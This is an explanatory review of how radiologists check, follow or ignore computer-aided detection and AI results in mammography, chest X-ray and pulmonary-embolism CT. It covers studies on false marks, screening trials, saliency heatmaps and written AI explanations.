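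*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in which one leading product placed an average of 2.06 marks per woman. Radiologists find about four cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, so they would see roughly 500 false marks for each correct one. A 2007 press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*, puts the figure at about 2,000, perhaps because it counts only cancers the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

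The software's marks could still help radiologists find cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women with interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result but before the next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, compared with 16.9%. The software had marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from healthy women.

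In 2007 Fenton, Taplin and Carney reported how computer-aided detection (CAD) performed in ordinary practice, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US centres, seven of which adopted it between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had a biopsy, but detection rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Across all the centres, accuracy as measured by AUC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). According to NIH, the researchers estimated that each additional cancer found with CAD came with 156 unnecessary recalls. That ratio is unreliable because the gain in detection was small enough to be due to chance.

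Radiologists in those years were new to the software and mostly read film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was routine. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was about the same. Radiologists using CAD found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which don't always become dangerous) but no more invasive cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD, so the result is hard to attribute to weaker radiologists choosing the software.

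CAD did better in England, where it was used in place of a second reader. British screening centres often have two people read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women in which most mammograms were read both by two people and by one person using CAD. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, and the pair recalled 3.4%. Since no group had a single reader without CAD, the trial can't show how much of the result was due to the software.

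### What readers did with the marks

Researchers who watched British readers at work found that their response to CAD was more complicated than the complete disregard the US studies might suggest.

Hartswood and Procter (1999), in *Computer-Aided Mammography*, observed work at six screening centres in Scotland and England and then studied an experimental system called PROMAM, which printed its marks on paper over a small copy of the mammogram. Three radiologists read 144 marked cases while thinking aloud, and they kept trying to explain why each mark was there. One radiologist could see nothing at a spot marked for calcium and worried about overriding the software, but she decided that if she couldn't see it, "it can't be that worrying".

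Radiologists explained some of PROMAM's marks wrongly. It tended to mark dense patches of tissue, which sometimes happened to lie where one breast differed from the other. Because such a difference can be a sign of cancer, radiologists thought PROMAM had marked the difference itself.

In a later test, five radiologists read about 2,000 old cases, including 102 cancers, in sets with and without PROMAM's marks. They soon learned what it tended to mark. One estimated that she could predict about half the marks. Another sometimes expected a feature to be marked and decided beforehand not to look at it again. Hartswood and Procter think predicting marks is useful because it implies that the reader has already assessed the feature. But readers also dismissed some marks after looking only at their shape or position on the paper sheet, so a cancer in a place known for false alarms would get the least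 attention.

The marks mattered most when a radiologist was undecided. The researchers had told the radiologists to treat a mark only as a reason to look. But in 11 of 16 interviews after sessions with marks, radiologists said the marks had affected at least one recall decision. One recalled a woman she would otherwise have cleared, and was not sure that was right.

Alberdi and colleagues found the same mixture of effects in a trial of a commercial CAD product. Fifty readers assessed 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no difference to sensitivity or specificity. Without them, readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741. If readers had acted on every correct mark, they would have missed 14.3% of cancers instead of 24.7%.

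The average combined improvements and declines in readers' decisions. Where the software had marked a cancer correctly, decisions were better with the marks in 147 cases and worse in 113. Where it had failed to mark the cancer, they were better in 73 and worse in 89. Most mammograms had marks, so readers reasonably enough took their absence as reassurance. In a follow-up with many cancers the software had missed, readers using CAD found 61% of the cancers, while a similar group without it found 73%. Such cancers are much rarer in real screening, so the harm would be smaller, but it would fall on women whose cancers were already hard to see.

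In the trial, the software did about as much harm as good, so a radiologist who ignored it completely would have done about as well overall.

### Using a score to choose one reader or two

Newer software scores the whole examination. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) applied one such system, with a scale from 1 to 10, to the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. For about a fifth of the women, the software gave a score of 10 and located the cancer correctly, and two radiologists looking back could see at least faint signs of it.

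The mammograms that AI scores highest contain most of the cancers that screening finds. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 92.7% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, as did 40.0% of interval cancers. A programme can therefore give the highest-scoring mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, though it would miss a few cancers. Of the 69 cancers found at screening with lower scores, 21 were picked out by only one of the two radiologists. Relying on one of the pair at random would miss about half of those 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found at screening.

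The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this arrangement. It randomly assigned women's mammograms either to be read by two radiologists, the usual practice, or to be scored first by software called Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software marked suspicious areas only on examinations with high scores, so most mammograms reached the radiologist without marks.

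If one examination in ten scores 10 and is read twice, while the rest are read once, screening 100 women takes 110 readings instead of 200. That is a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

### More cancers found in Sweden and Germany

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The full trial's results are clearer, and Germany's PRAIM study found a difference in the same direction.

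| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to needless treatment, so finding more cancers is not a benefit in itself. If the additional cancers found with AI are dangerous ones, there should be fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, in the following years. The MASAI results published in January 2026 showed 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the plausible range was from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more. This is good evidence that AI does not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but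 only weak evidence that it reduces them.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, also cites a gain in sensitivity of 6.7 percentage points, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 6.4 of about 8 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 of about 6.8 without it. It would have risen even if every additional cancer had been harmless, because those cancers still count as detected. The experts consider the additional cancers a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Slow-growing cancers can also fit that description, so interval cancers are a better test of benefit, but the results for them are not yet conclusive.

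PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but had no random assignment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites chose whether to use a viewer with AI between July 2021 and February 2023. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between the examinations read with and without AI, but unmeasured differences could remain. German practice still required two radiologists for every mammogram, so the software didn't reduce the number of readings. With AI, 17.9% of recalled women had cancer, against 14.9% without it. This is the reverse of the older US result, in which recalls rose and detection did not.

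In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists first read each case without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high enough AI score sent a case to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists could therefore dismiss a high score only after discussing the case with colleagues.

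Evidence from Britain is at an earlier stage. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's software, used 115,973 old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. The researchers then ran the software live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without affecting the women's care, so British readers in that project have not yet had to decide what to do with its results.

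### Did the readers engage with single results?

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. Radiologists in the AI group may have found more cancers because the AI's marks pointed out something they would have missed, because a score of 10 made them look harder, or because they had far fewer normal mammograms to read. Comparing results between the two groups of women can't separate these causes or show how often a radiologist rejected a correct mark.

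Even if a radiologist in MASAI barely glanced at the software's marks, its score still determined whether a colleague also read the mammogram. Only one radiologist read a mammogram that scored 4. If that radiologist also relaxed because of the low score, as readers of the older software did when they saw no marks, a cancer there would have had neither a second reader nor the first reader's full attention. There is no sign in the interval cancers that this happened often, though it can't be ruled out for particular kinds of cancer.

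PRAIM shows more of what individual readers did. Its viewer labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning showed the location and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The warning appeared in about 4,000 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in about 1,100. Those led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so more than a third of the women recalled this way had cancer.

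Radiologists also recalled about 1,900 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. One cancer for every 95 women recalled is a low yield by the programme's usual standard, but radiologists who always accepted the label would have missed those 20 cancers.

Radiologists turned down nearly three in four warnings, and these are harder to judge. Some of the women whose warnings were rejected may have had a cancer that appeared later, and only follow-up would show how many. Even so, radiologists who rejected most warnings and found 204 cancers by accepting the rest were plainly weighing them, which the Urbanside radiologists seldom did with their marks. PRAIM's warnings appeared in about 1.5% of examinations, and only when the software and the radiologist disagreed, so each was worth a minute of attention.

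Most US hospitals have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reader for the software to replace. AI would have to improve that radiologist's judgment. The older software failed to do that in both large US studies, and MASAI and PRAIM tested the newer software only in programmes that normally use two readers.

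## Do heatmaps and written explanations help a radiologist catch a wrong AI result?

The safety-net warnings in Germany's PRAIM study showed radiologists where the software suspected cancer, but not why. Developers have tried to give reasons through written explanations and saliency heatmaps, which are coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. Both can make a result more convincing even when it is wrong. There is little evidence that either helps radiologists catch errors, and what there is suggests that they mainly help those who know the subject well.

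### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

A common way to make a heatmap is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works without retraining on a trained convolutional network, such as one that scores chest X-rays for nodules.

1. The network's last convolutional layer contains a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. Call the value in row i and column j of the kth map Aᵏᵢⱼ.
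2. The software works out how fast the nodule score, y, would rise if that value rose slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. It averages the gradients over all Z cells of the map. The average, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, measures how much the pattern matters to the nodule score.
4. It multiplies each map by its α, adds the maps together and sets any negative total to zero. In symbols, the heatmap is L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.
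5. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often with red for the highest values.

In an invented example, a network detects two patterns, whose α values are 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the upper right lung, the first pattern has the value 4 and the second 0, so the total is 2 (0.5 × 4) and the cell turns red. In a cell beside the heart, the values are 0 and 3, so the total is −0.6 (−0.2 × 3). The heatmap sets negative totals to zero, so this cell stays uncoloured and the radiologist can't see that something beside the heart lowered the nodule score.

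The heatmap is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, its grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, five times the width of a five-millimetre nodule.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network's result, but not what the network detected there. The same red patch could mean that the network responded to a nodule, two crossing ribs or a speck on the detector. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a similar limit in their heatmap method, Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cat, it easily locates the animal but doesn't make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat". They therefore multiplied the heatmap by a finer map from a method called Guided Backpropagation, which brings out details such as stripes, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

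A heatmap doesn't show how sure the network is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency heatmaps the lowest average score of the techniques they tried, and one complained that the maps didn't show the network's certainty.

### Does the heatmap depend on what the network learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made new heatmaps as they went. The Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same, even when every weight was random and the network could no longer recognise anything.

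In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the meaningless labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of each picture. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. On a chest X-ray, an outline of the ribs and heart would look reasonable to a radiologist whatever the network had concluded.

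*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a heatmap method passes a sanity check depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, with a network trained to label only one of them. The heatmap method Guided Backpropagation passed because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a network would look like.

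The results on chest X-rays were different again. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scrambled networks trained to detect collapsed lungs or pneumonia. Five of eight heatmap methods failed the test on collapsed lungs and two failed on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed both times, but XRAI, the best of the eight at locating disease, passed neither. A hospital therefore can't assume that a heatmap method that passed on photographs, or on another disease, will pass on its own scans.

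Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the heatmaps from the two copies. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps for collapsed lungs scored between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the method used to make them. Two networks that outlined the collapsed area directly scored 0.98. After a software update, a radiologist could therefore see the same answer for a patient but a noticeably different heatmap.

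### Does the coloured area contain the disease?

Heatmaps are meant to show a physician whether the model used the same areas of the image as a human reader or irrelevant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This works only if the heatmap highlights the disease at least when the model is right.

Arun and colleagues scored each heatmap by how well it covered the diseased pixels and avoided the others, with 1 as a perfect score. They compared the heatmaps with a network trained to locate the disease, and with an average of all the diseased regions in the training and validation images, which is the same whatever the patient's X-ray shows.

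| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average region, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

From most of the heatmap methods, a radiologist would have learned no more about the location of pneumonia than from a picture of where it usually appears. Only XRAI was significantly better than that picture. To locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained on images with the disease location marked.

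*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from the CheXpert test set, and a separate group outlined the same findings. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its overlap with the first pair's outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, numerous or irregular in shape. Grad-CAM beat the second group on two findings, both involving areas of lung that have lost their air.

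The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of X-rays. Saporta and colleagues measured overlap only on X-rays where the network had correctly found something, so these badly placed heatmaps accompanied correct results. A radiologist who treated a misplaced heatmap as a sign of error would have rejected many correct results.

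When a heatmap highlights the wrong area, the network may have relied on something irrelevant, or the heatmap method may misrepresent the network. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which. They found that Grad-CAM's regions were more accurate when the network was more confident. A scattered heatmap may therefore suggest that a result is unreliable, though the confidence score would show this more directly. The study does not establish what heatmaps look like on false alarms, which is what a radiologist trying to catch an error most needs to know.

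These tests are several years old, but Grad-CAM has done no better in later work on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none accurately located its core. Some developers now try to build the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, for instance, describes a chest X-ray network that works on patches of the image, so that the map comes from the network's own calculation. Its developers test that map against the regions in Saporta's collection.

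### What physicians did when the advice was wrong

A better heatmap would help only if physicians used it to reject wrong results. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) studied this with chest X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read the X-rays with AI advice. Local explanations pointed to a specific area of the X-ray, while global explanations gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations.

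AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that when the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with local explanations, which point to a place on the image, and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations therefore made correct advice more effective but did not help physicians catch wrong advice.

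Local explanations could still be the better choice overall. If a tool were right in 90% of cases and these rates held, physicians would be right in about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones. Both groups would be less accurate than the tool alone. At these rates, local explanations would lead to more correct answers than global ones for any tool that was right more than a quarter of the time. AuntMinnie gives no accuracy for unaided reading, so the figures don't show how many of the physicians misled by wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it.

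Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with local explanations. Paul Yi, a senior author of the study, told Applied Radiology that these physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was accurate. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected physicians without their being aware of it, so a hospital can't rely on asking its radiologists whether an explanation misleads them.

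Eye tracking gives some idea of what happens in those seconds. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2025), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then again without the boxes at least two weeks later. The radiologists believed the boxes came from AI, but the researchers had chosen which ones would be wrong. When a box was correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. They also looked at more of the rest of the lungs. The boxes evidently prompted them to check, much as the circles did for the chest radiologists at Urbanside.

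On 12 healthy X-rays, the researchers had put a box on something harmless, such as overlapping ribs. Without the box, two of the radiologists misread none of these X-rays. With it, one of them misread one and the other misread two. The third radiologist misread five without the box and ten with it. The third also spent a median of about five seconds on an X-ray with a correct box, while the other two spent 13 to 15. Three people are far too few to show that haste caused the errors, but the result fits the idea that a marked location helps only a radiologist who takes the time to examine it.

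### Explanations in sentences

Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation contains statements that may be false, and a radiologist can check them. If the text mentions cysts in the kidneys, the radiologist can look for them. Language models that accept images now write such explanations, and *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors in them.

One test used 50 difficult cases, each with a single image and one unambiguous diagnosis. Four experienced radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5, the best of five AI models, scored 30%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%. The models were run in August 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 seconds to 66.

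The types of error may stay relevant longer than the scores. The researchers told the models to answer with only a diagnosis, but they also studied the reasoning text that GPT-5 and the other models produced before answering. They sorted the errors into six main types. The last column of the table shows what a radiologist could have used to notice each type.

| Error | What GPT-5 did | What could reveal it |
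|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Missed a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder | Nothing in the text |
| Over-detection | Reported cysts in both kidneys, which were normal | A look at the kidneys |
| Mislocalization | Found a cyst in the centre of the chest but not that it lay in the heart | Tracing the cyst's position |
| Misinterpretation | Noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder | Knowing which injury raises the collarbone |
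| Premature closure | Settled on a brainstem disease after one finding and missed a congenital syndrome | Knowing the alternatives |
| Findings that contradict the summary | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal | Reading the text closely |

A radiologist can spot only the last of these errors from the text alone. Catching the others requires going back to the image or already knowing the disease, and the text gives no clue to a finding the model missed. Datta and colleagues describe some patterns with terms from psychology, such as anchoring, but caution that these are observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. The reasoning text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but it is still useful for checking, since a statement that normal kidneys contain cysts is wrong however the model arrived at it.

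Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether readers catch wrong AI suggestions. They published the study in *Radiology* in August 2026, and RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes it. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first alone and then with suggested diagnoses and written rationales. The suggestions came at random from either a model based on GPT-5, which was right in 76% of cases, or GPT-4o, which was right in 27%.

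Better-argued rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a reader would accept 30% of wrong suggestions with a weaker rationale, a better-argued one would raise that to about 42%. Expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower 30% to about 19%. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This supports the Urbanside routine of forming an opinion before opening the AI result.

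Lee's team concluded that explanations help readers who can critically appraise them. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Every reader in the assisted session received a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether novices would have done better with a diagnosis alone. The cases also came from a teaching collection, and RT Medical notes that they were probably harder than those in an ordinary day's work.

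### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation helps radiologists catch errors only if it is less convincing when the result is wrong. The invented chest tool used earlier to explain accuracy measures flagged 270 scans, 90 of them (33%) correctly. Suppose each flag now comes with an explanation, which radiologists find convincing for 81 of the 90 correct flags and 153 of the 180 false alarms. A flag with a convincing explanation is then right in 81 of 234 cases, or 35%, barely more than before. If radiologists find the explanation convincing for only 36 of the false alarms, a flag with a convincing explanation is right in 81 of 117 cases, or 69%.

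The explanations in both versions are equally persuasive when the AI's flag is correct, so a study limited to correct advice could not tell the versions apart. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* has this limitation, because its participants received only accurate advice, with or without marks on the X-ray. Measuring trust doesn't solve the problem either, because trust that rises equally for right and wrong results makes errors harder to catch. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies.

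How many false alarms a radiologist catches depends on what the explanation lets them check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared explanations for software that judges how far a cancer has spread. With one type, radiologists could check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but they couldn't check how the software got from the lesions to a stage. They had the most trust in the type that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more effort to understand. Before choosing that type over the others, a hospital would need to know how often radiologists trusted it when the stage was wrong.

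## Do radiologists in other hospitals check, follow or ignore AI results?

Radiologists outside Urbanside do all three, but nobody has reliable figures for how often. In the largest study, the radiologist's report usually matched the software's result, but a match can mean the radiologist followed the software, checked it, or reached the same answer without looking at it. In interviews, British radiologists have described a good deal of checking, though one admitted checking less than before.

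### An orange alert for a blood clot

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis, uses 117,063 CT scans that doctors at a large US academic health system ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The scans date from 2012 to 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites switched on the AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. The findings on agreement between radiologists and the AI are based on the 53,880 scans with AI results, fewer than half of the total.

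The software is a neural network trained on more than 15,000 scans that experts had labeled. It classifies each new scan as showing a clot or not. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows a bright orange alert with a preview of the relevant slice and a heatmap over the suspicious area. The radiologist can open the full scan from the alert. If it detects no clot, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator.

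This output is fairly easy to check. The patient receives a dye that makes blood vessels look bright on the scan, so a clot appears as a dark gap inside a vessel. A radiologist who doubts the alert can look for the gap on that slice, just as the chest radiologists at Urbanside could look for a nodule inside a circle.

The table converts the study's percentages into counts for 10,000 scans.

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot | Total |
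|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags a clot | 892 | 174 | 1,066 |
| Software does not flag a clot | 157 | 8,777 | 8,934 |
| Total | 1,049 | 8,951 | 10,000 |

Radiologists agreed with 892 of the AI's 1,066 flags (84%) and with 98% of its negative results. The study's headline figure for negative results is 97% because it averages the radiologists' individual rates, so a radiologist who read seven scans counts as much as one who read a thousand.

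Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the software's negative results more readily than its positive ones, but the table gives little support for this. The two kinds of disagreement are about equally common (174 and 157). The percentages differ mainly because there are eight times as many negative results as positive ones.

Radiologists who never looked at the software could have produced the same numbers, if it flagged 85% of the scans on which they found a clot and left 98% of the others unflagged. The radiologists reported clots in 10.11% of scans before the software arrived and 10.25% afterwards, which suggests that it changed few diagnoses. It could still have added some diagnoses and removed about as many others.

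### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags over time?

In the first year, radiologists reported no clot on about 30% of the scans that the software had flagged. This fell to about 12% by the second year, then roughly levelled off. Radiologists disagreed with 2% to 3% of the software's negative results throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the falling rejection rate. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, which would justify rejecting fewer of them. Or they may have developed automation bias and begun to accept flags that their own reading should have led them to reject.

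The rate of clot diagnoses offers a rough test of whether radiologists were deferring more to the AI. With 1,066 flags per 10,000 scans, a drop in rejections from 30% to 12% means that radiologists accepted about 190 more flags. If they were deferring to flags they would once have rejected, the share of scans with a reported clot should have risen by almost two percentage points, from about 10% to 12%. The researchers saw no discernible change. This is evidence against growing deference but doesn't rule it out, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, which could have hidden an increase in reported clots.

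The flat rate is also a problem for the learning explanation, since radiologists who had learned to accept correct flags would have reported more clots. A third possibility is that the software raised fewer false alarms in later years, so radiologists had fewer to reject. According to the study, the interface improved but the core functionality was consistent. The mix of hospitals also changed, because five of the eight sites started using the software after the first year had begun.

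Radiologists also need feedback to learn, and they seldom find out what happened to a patient after signing the report. But they could have learned from the preview slices. A radiologist who overlooks a small clot and then sees it plainly in the preview has a reason to look more carefully at the next alert. To distinguish such learning from automation bias, independent experts would have to reread the flagged scans from the first and later years without knowing what the software or the first radiologist had concluded.

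Concern about patients' reactions may also discourage radiologists from rejecting AI flags. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had been screened for lung cancer. Participants who read that the radiologist had recommended less testing than the AI rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation at 4.01 out of 6 on average. The average was 4.63 when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, about the same as when the two agreed. Radiologists who expect this reaction have a reason to accept a doubtful flag, although nobody has shown that it influenced those reading the clot scans.

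### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Radiologists at the 95th percentile for rejecting flags rejected about 65% of them in the first year, 30% two years later and about 50% by the fifth year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may at first have deferred too much and then returned to more independent judgment.

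Some radiologists saw very few flags, which could explain much of this variation. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read 300 between them. At the usual flagging rate, that means about 32 flags, or less than one each. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%, but two flags are too few to show how she usually responds. The 42 busiest radiologists read more than three-quarters of the scans and rejected 16.3% of flags on average, close to the rate for everyone.

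Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of AI flags and male radiologists 18.0%. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the study made many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Years of experience made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during the day and 15.4% at night, when they might be more tired, but this gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### What a mouse pointer can show

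The software also logged whether a radiologist moved the mouse pointer over the preview in an alert. The researchers used this hovering as their measure of engagement and sorted 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered.

| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Agreement was highest in the third group and ten points lower in the first and last groups. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely hover may bypass the alerts and rely on their own judgment, while those who hover most may examine the evidence and find reasons to reject the alert. In the terms used at Urbanside, the first group would be unengaged and the last engaged.

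The log can't confirm this. On average, radiologists had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 98% of cases. A radiologist who had just found the clot herself had little reason to look at a small preview of it, and she could check the software's finding on the full scan instead. A low hover rate is therefore compatible with careful reading.

Disagreeing with the software may also lead radiologists to hover over the preview. A radiologist who sees no clot and then gets an orange alert will want to know where the software found one. Those who often disagree with the software would then hover more often, even if the preview never changed their minds.

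The log doesn't measure how long anyone looked, either. It gives a hover duration of exactly one minute for every radiologist, which suggests that the system recorded a fixed value. A glance and a careful comparison would therefore look the same in the log. Hovering seems to have taken radiologists little time. The median time from a flag to a signed report was 17.0 minutes with hovering and 18.2 without.

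### Were the radiologists right to disagree?

The clot study has no independent record of whether the radiologist or the AI was right, so its agreement figures don't measure accuracy. The closest substitute is a second scan. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days.

In some of these patients, only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, radiologist and software agreed in 54% of these cases that there was none. The radiologists may still have been right to overrule the software, because doctors treat clots with blood thinners and a clot that was there on the first scan may have gone by the second. Even when radiologist and software had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second in only 36% of cases.

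In the opposite case, the software had flagged a clot and the radiologist had rejected it. On the second scan, both found no clot in 65% of these patients, and both found one in 31%. The radiologist may have missed the clots in that 31% on the first scan, or they may have formed in the meantime. Judging from the percentages, only about 26 patients were in this group and about 48 in the previous one. The figures leave out patients who never returned for a second scan, including any who died of a missed clot.

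Agreement between radiologists and AI can be misleading. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) covers a different use of such software, finding clots on scans ordered for other reasons. It includes 1,225 patients who had a routine CT and then a dedicated clot scan within 30 days. Radiologists had reported a definite or possible clot on 91 of the routine scans. The software had flagged 54 of those, and the later scan confirmed a clot in 42 of the 54. Of the 37 it had not flagged, the later scan confirmed a clot in 19.

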